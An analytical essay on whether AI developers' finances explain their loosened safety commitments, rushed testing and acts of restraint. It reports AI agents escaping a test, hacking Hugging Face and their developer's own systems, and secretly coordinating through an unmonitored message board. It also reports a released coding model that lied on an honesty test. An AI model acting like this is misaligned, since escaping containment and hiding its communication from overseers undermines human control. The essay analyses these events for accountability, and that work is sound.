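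The finding did not require a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, to pursue ambitious security research, and to test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. It includes protecting such models from theft by the most capable states only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to provide roughly that level of security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Otherwise, it would have had to pause or use the footnote about competitors. The old threshold concerned what a model could do, so it might not have applied yet. Still, Anthropic removed the requirement less than nine months before it announced that it had reached the revised threshold, so the February rewrite may soon make a practical difference.

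The appendix on competitors may not restrain Anthropic either. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, the company can say that it has no clear lead and so no duty to delay on that ground.

### Four explanations for the changes

The table rates how well each of four explanations accounts for the main changes. The ratings are judgements based on when each change was made, the reasons given for it and the cost of the limit.

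| Change | Capital commitments | Rivals | Absent regulation | Thresholds hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assesses models less often, 2024 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Anthropic excludes insiders from its security standard, 2025 | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Three developers make safeguards depend on rivals, 2024–25 | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
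| Anthropic redefines its research threshold, July 2026 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60 to 90, November 2026 | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Rivalry and the absence of regulation are hard to separate because each matters mainly when the other is present. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it probably does not explain Anthropic's February rewrite, because the company covers its legal duties in a separate document.

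Over the whole period, Anthropic mostly weakened promises that could delay a model and strengthened promises to publish information. Pressure to avoid delays explains this pattern better than difficult measurement, which alone should produce corrections in both directions. That pressure could come from rivals, investors or both. Some changes do fit the measurement explanation. In May 2026, Anthropic raised the level of skill a model must supply to count as a serious biological danger, but lowered the scale of disaster that a resulting weapon must be able to cause.

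Capital commitments are a more plausible contributing cause of the change to Anthropic's promise to pause than of the other changes. By February 2026, Anthropic had signed very large contracts, and an open-ended pause could have cost it far more than a 90-day wait. But the reasons Anthropic gave would apply equally to a developer without such contracts, and nobody has published internal evidence that the contracts influenced the decision.

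#### Funding rounds and the listing

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 12 days after it announced a $30 billion funding round, and OpenAI published its clause about rivals about two weeks after announcing a $40 billion round. The timing looks suspicious, but when companies raise money frequently, some policy changes will fall close to a funding round by chance. Suppose a company raises money every six months, and a policy change counts as close if it comes within a month before or after a round. Each change has a one in three chance of being close, so the chance that at least one of eight unrelated changes is close is 96 per cent.

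A company that loosened its limits because it was short of cash would probably have done so before a funding round, not just after one. A change made just after a round could still be connected to the funding if investors were told about it in advance or the company wanted to meet their expectations later, but the dates alone don't establish either.

Financial incentives alone explain the listing even less well. Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold while it was trying to sell shares, perhaps because METR had just published its criticism and because securities law punishes misleading statements. The disclosure was also fairly easy to make, since it did not force the company to stop. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not panic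 at a modest delay.

#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Records of the discussions before February 2026 would be the most direct evidence. Capital commitments would become a much stronger explanation if drafts or board papers compared the cost of a pause with payments due to suppliers, and rivalry would become a much stronger one if they covered only what OpenAI and Google might do. These records can mislead, however, because executives who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing down financial motives.

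Anthropic's later conduct would be a better test of its motives. If OpenAI and Google each adopted a 60-day waiting period that outside evaluators could verify, Anthropic would lose its main competitive reason for waiting only 14 days. If it still waited only 14, pressure from investors or the need to pay its bills would become a more likely explanation. Compliance with a law requiring every developer to wait 60 days would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic would have to obey whatever its motives.

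Researchers could also look for cases where independent evaluators agree that a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer still weakens the response it had promised. The difficulty of measurement could not explain that decision. If a developer restored a costly limit soon after a large funding round, when little else had changed, its finances had probably kept it from doing so earlier.

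## Releases and contracts that were hurried, delayed or refused

A developer can weaken a written limit and still hold back a dangerous model, or keep the limit and hurry anyway. The table lists eight decisions that critics have called hasty or that companies have presented as cautious. As before, the estimates for delayed models assume that a new model adds 10 per cent to revenue. The OpenAI estimates also rely on press reports that its revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025, and was running at about $20 billion a year at the start of 2026.

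| Date | Decision | Revenue at stake | Stated reason | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o after about a week of safety tests | $30m per month of delay | It had cut no corners | Losing money, worth about $86bn |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives some testers of its o3 model only days | $110m per month of delay | Automated tests are faster | Had just announced a $40bn funding round |
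| August 2025 | xAI releases a coding model that fails its own honesty limit | Unknown, probably small | The limit was not meant for coding models | Losing money, not yet part of SpaceX |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without disputed safeguards | $170m per month of delay | Its framework did not require them | Planning to spend about $600bn on compute |
| February 2026 | Google upgrades Gemini's Deep Think mode without publishing new risk tests | Unknown | Earlier tests still applied | Large advertising profits |
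| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Up to $200m under the agreement, perhaps billions elsewhere | Claude was not safe for two of the uses | Had just announced a $30bn funding round |
| April 2026 | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | $0.8bn over two months | Defenders needed time to fix software | Growing fast, with the same new funding |
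| July to September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its Astra model | $330m per month of delay | Safeguards had to catch up | Using about $3.75bn of cash a month |

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

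The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, including o3. GPT-4's testers had months, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Shorter testing isn't less careful if a week of automated tests finds as much as people once found in months. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of, and the tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that other dangers take time to find.

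The *Financial Times* attributed OpenAI's haste over o3 to competition. A shortage of cash is a poor explanation, because OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round about two weeks earlier. Most of that money was due later, but a month's delay would have cost only roughly $110 million.

OpenAI's testing has since improved, at least in breadth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks the company first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more outside testers. But the index doesn't show how long each test lasts.

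### Releases that strained a company's own rules

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Midas Project complained that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI announced in its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

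OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work alone over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability, in which case the rule could hardly ever take effect. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording had been clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

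xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025 it promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models often act without supervision.

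Google is the most useful of the three cases for judging the role of money, because it needed outside capital least. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The upgraded mode scored 84.6 per cent on one demanding reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgrade, then that Google had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher thinks this suggests that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. Google may well have tested it properly, but nobody outside the company could check during the seven days before those documents came out.

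Financial pressure can also affect how a company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in, but his account is unusually direct evidence that the people who interpret test results feel pressure from the cost of delay.

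### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in important software, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

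Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the same model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as certain questions about hacking or biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.85 billion a month in the second quarter. If Fable 5 raised that by a tenth, the two-month wait cost about $0.8 billion in revenue.

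Critics suggested two commercial motives for the restriction. One was publicity, since describing a model as too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful. The other was future sales, since the launch partners included some of Anthropic's largest suppliers and investors, and any of them might become a bigger customer after trying the model. But some independent observers thought the danger justified the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison titled a post on the day of the announcement *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

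The other suggestion was that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone. Compute was scarce. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately after that until supply caught up, according to Quartz (2026). But a company short of chips can raise its price or ration use, as Anthropic did in June, without turning away customers who would pay in full. Anthropic had already set a price for Mythos Preview, two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. *The Day After Mythos*, an essay on the episode, is also sceptical of both explanations.

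The shortage does make the decision a smaller sacrifice. If customers were already using nearly all of Anthropic's chips, sales of a new model would partly have replaced sales of older ones, and the wait would have cost less than $0.8 billion.

#### Safety measures that also hinder competitors

The release of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to separate safety from self-interest. Anthropic began keeping records of all use for 30 days, even for businesses it had promised not to keep records on, and said it needed the records to catch misuse. It also planned to make the model secretly less useful to anyone building a competing frontier model. It argued that helping other developers go faster would add to the danger, and estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03 per cent of use. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when the restriction was applied.

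Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic sincerely believes these justifications and that they also suit its business. The records could be valuable if Anthropic trained on them, which it said it would not do, and the limits on AI development hold back its rivals. Sincerity therefore doesn't show whether a safety measure is costly to the company. A better test is whether the measure would still make sense without any commercial benefit. Withholding Mythos Preview passes that test fairly easily, but secretly weakening the product for competitors does not.

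In June the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, after learning that someone had got round the safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the interruption lasted roughly three weeks and ended once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

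Stratechery adds that the report of the weakness apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers. Amazon may not have expected such a drastic response, but it seems to have helped restrain Anthropic without any votes, by passing on what it knew.

### OpenAI's pause after its agents escaped

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

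OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, put off its release and held back its own largest planned training run until 28 August. Four days after restarting the run, it announced in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold but now had strong enough safeguards for release.

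The pause was narrow. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, so OpenAI lost little revenue immediately. The new precautions will cost more over time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored activity. This is a continuing expense for OpenAI, which was already short of money.

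OpenAI's tests suggest that the work on Astra made it safer. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model, so about one in twelve still got past this layer of defence. OpenAI had started some of the training behind these results long before the pause, so the extra weeks can't explain all of the improvement.

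#### Whether the pause served OpenAI

OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Fixing such a weakness protects the company as much as the public. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said more researchers would have followed if OpenAI had not paused. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and another escape could have ruined the listing.

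The attack points to earlier carelessness. OpenAI's staff said at a security conference that the agents had worked together for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The company had closely monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that watching agents' records closely is basic. The episode is therefore evidence that OpenAI was hasty before July and restrained afterward, although its finances had hardly changed in between.

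Anthropic did not pause, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and around the start of September it released an improved model, Fable 5.1, while customers were still waiting for Astra. OpenAI paused despite being under more financial strain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strain decided such matters. But the two companies did not face the same danger. OpenAI's agents had done more damage, and it thought one of its models might be Critical. A week of extra work probably removed more risk at OpenAI, so a company no more cautious than Anthropic might also have waited longer in its place.

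### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon dispute is better documented than any other decision in the table because Anthropic's lawsuit made its negotiations public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, and already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing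 law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from government work, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

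#### The cost to Anthropic

The agreement itself was worth only $100 million a year, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The wider ban was a much larger threat. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court in March that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of defence-related revenue in 2026, and "multiple billions" across the whole business if customers read the ban broadly, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help, so it had a reason to give high estimates. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, which more than offset any loss.

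The legal dispute continues. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. According to Nolan, the company has warned investors that the conflict could damage its reputation however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

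Refusing also brought commercial benefits. Downloads of Claude jumped, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the decision appealed to people Anthropic might want to hire. Giving in could have driven away its own staff. But Anthropic could not count on these benefits, while Hegseth had told it about the penalties in advance. Of the three acts of restraint, this one is the best evidence that a developer will knowingly risk a lot of revenue to keep a limit. Anthropic may still have doubted that the government would impose the penalties, since Hegseth also threatened in the same meeting to treat Claude as indispensable.

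It is unclear how much harm the refusal prevented. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, as it did with OpenAI and xAI.

Their willingness only partly fits a financial explanation. OpenAI needed revenue more than Anthropic did, but xAI by then belonged to SpaceX. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it defied the Pentagon, so its finances can't explain why it gave up one limit and kept the other. It probably treated them differently because a pause would have made it lose ground to competitors in developing AI, while losing the Pentagon would mainly reduce its sales.

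### What the safety index measures

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it is useful to compare companies on the same questions. The Future of Life Institute publishes such a comparison about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, harm that AI is already causing, and governance. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

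The table also lists the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and each company's main source of capital.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 | Main source of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | Alphabet |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | Its own advertising business |
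| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | Outside investors |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | Alibaba |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | Outside investors, then SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | Its founder's hedge fund |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | Outside investors |

OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic fell 0.04 short of a B-. No company did well on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that category.

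#### Weaknesses of the index

The index largely measures what companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly on other indicators too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. These are the four lowest-scoring companies. The scores can't show whether careless companies were less willing to answer or the experts marked these four down for lack of information.

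The institute has campaigned for years against the risks of advanced AI, and several of the experts share its concerns. A panel with other views might weigh the indicators differently. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

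The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the grades don't reflect Fable 5, the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's pause. The grades apply to companies rather than individual models, so a company with an excellent published policy could quietly release a poorly tested model without its grade changing.

### Whether developers under financial strain behave worse

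Among the five American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on outside capital, average 2.47, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have rich parents, average 1.33. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on outside capital made developers careless. The other four companies don't support that theory either. Alibaba Cloud, which has a wealthy parent, scores almost exactly the same as Z.ai, which relies on investors.

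This counts against a simple link between needing money and neglecting safety, but five companies are too few to show that having a rich parent company makes developers less careful. Even if finances had no effect on the scores, the two independent companies would take the top two places one time in ten. The companies' origins could also explain the result. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared advanced AI and hired others who shared that fear, whereas Meta and Google added AI to existing businesses built for other reasons. A concern with safety could raise the two independent companies' scores by more than financial pressure lowers them.

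Comparing each company with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines, removes that difference. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 in the year to July 2026, when it signed most of its very large compute contracts. OpenAI's rose by 0.18 while its spending plans grew. xAI's fell by 0.58, although it joined a richer company in February. If financial commitments had a large effect on everything the index measures, at least Anthropic's score should have dropped.

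The index could easily miss a smaller effect. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions, and new laws in California and Europe made companies publish more, which would raise their scores even if they became less careful. The index also wouldn't show that a company had cut a test from five weeks to three.

The eight decisions show no consistent link to the companies' finances either. OpenAI gave o3's testers little time just after announcing a huge funding round, and its clearest pause came when it was spending cash faster than ever. Google, which had the least need to hurry, upgraded Deep Think before publishing new tests. Anthropic showed restraint twice within two months of a $30 billion funding round, which fits the idea that companies with more money can afford more caution, but it also weakened its policy during those two months.

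Financial strain might still have a small effect that these comparisons miss. A struggling company may respond to a visible disaster as firmly as a rich one, because another disaster could put it out of business, but spend less on preventing dangers that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is consistent with this, since it monitored only part of its agents' work before the attack and much more afterwards. It is equally consistent with an honest mistake that the company then corrected.

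### Decisions that outsiders never see

Companies choose which acts of caution to announce, and they prefer those that make them look good. Outsiders usually learn of haste through a leak, a lawsuit or a watchdog, and some companies attract far more of this attention than others. If two developers each shorten five tests in a year, but outsiders learn of four cases at the first and one at the second, the first will seem four times as hasty. OpenAI accounts for three of the five cases of haste in the table, but it is also the best-known AI company and has many former employees who talk to journalists, while Google's employees may say less.

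Some restraint never becomes public, such as a decision not to start a training run or bid for a contract. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly because it feared starting a race. It may have lost the lead in consumer chatbots as a result, which would be worth far more than any sum in the table. Most people learned of the decision only later, from Anthropic itself, and a competitor that made a similar choice and kept quiet would get no credit.
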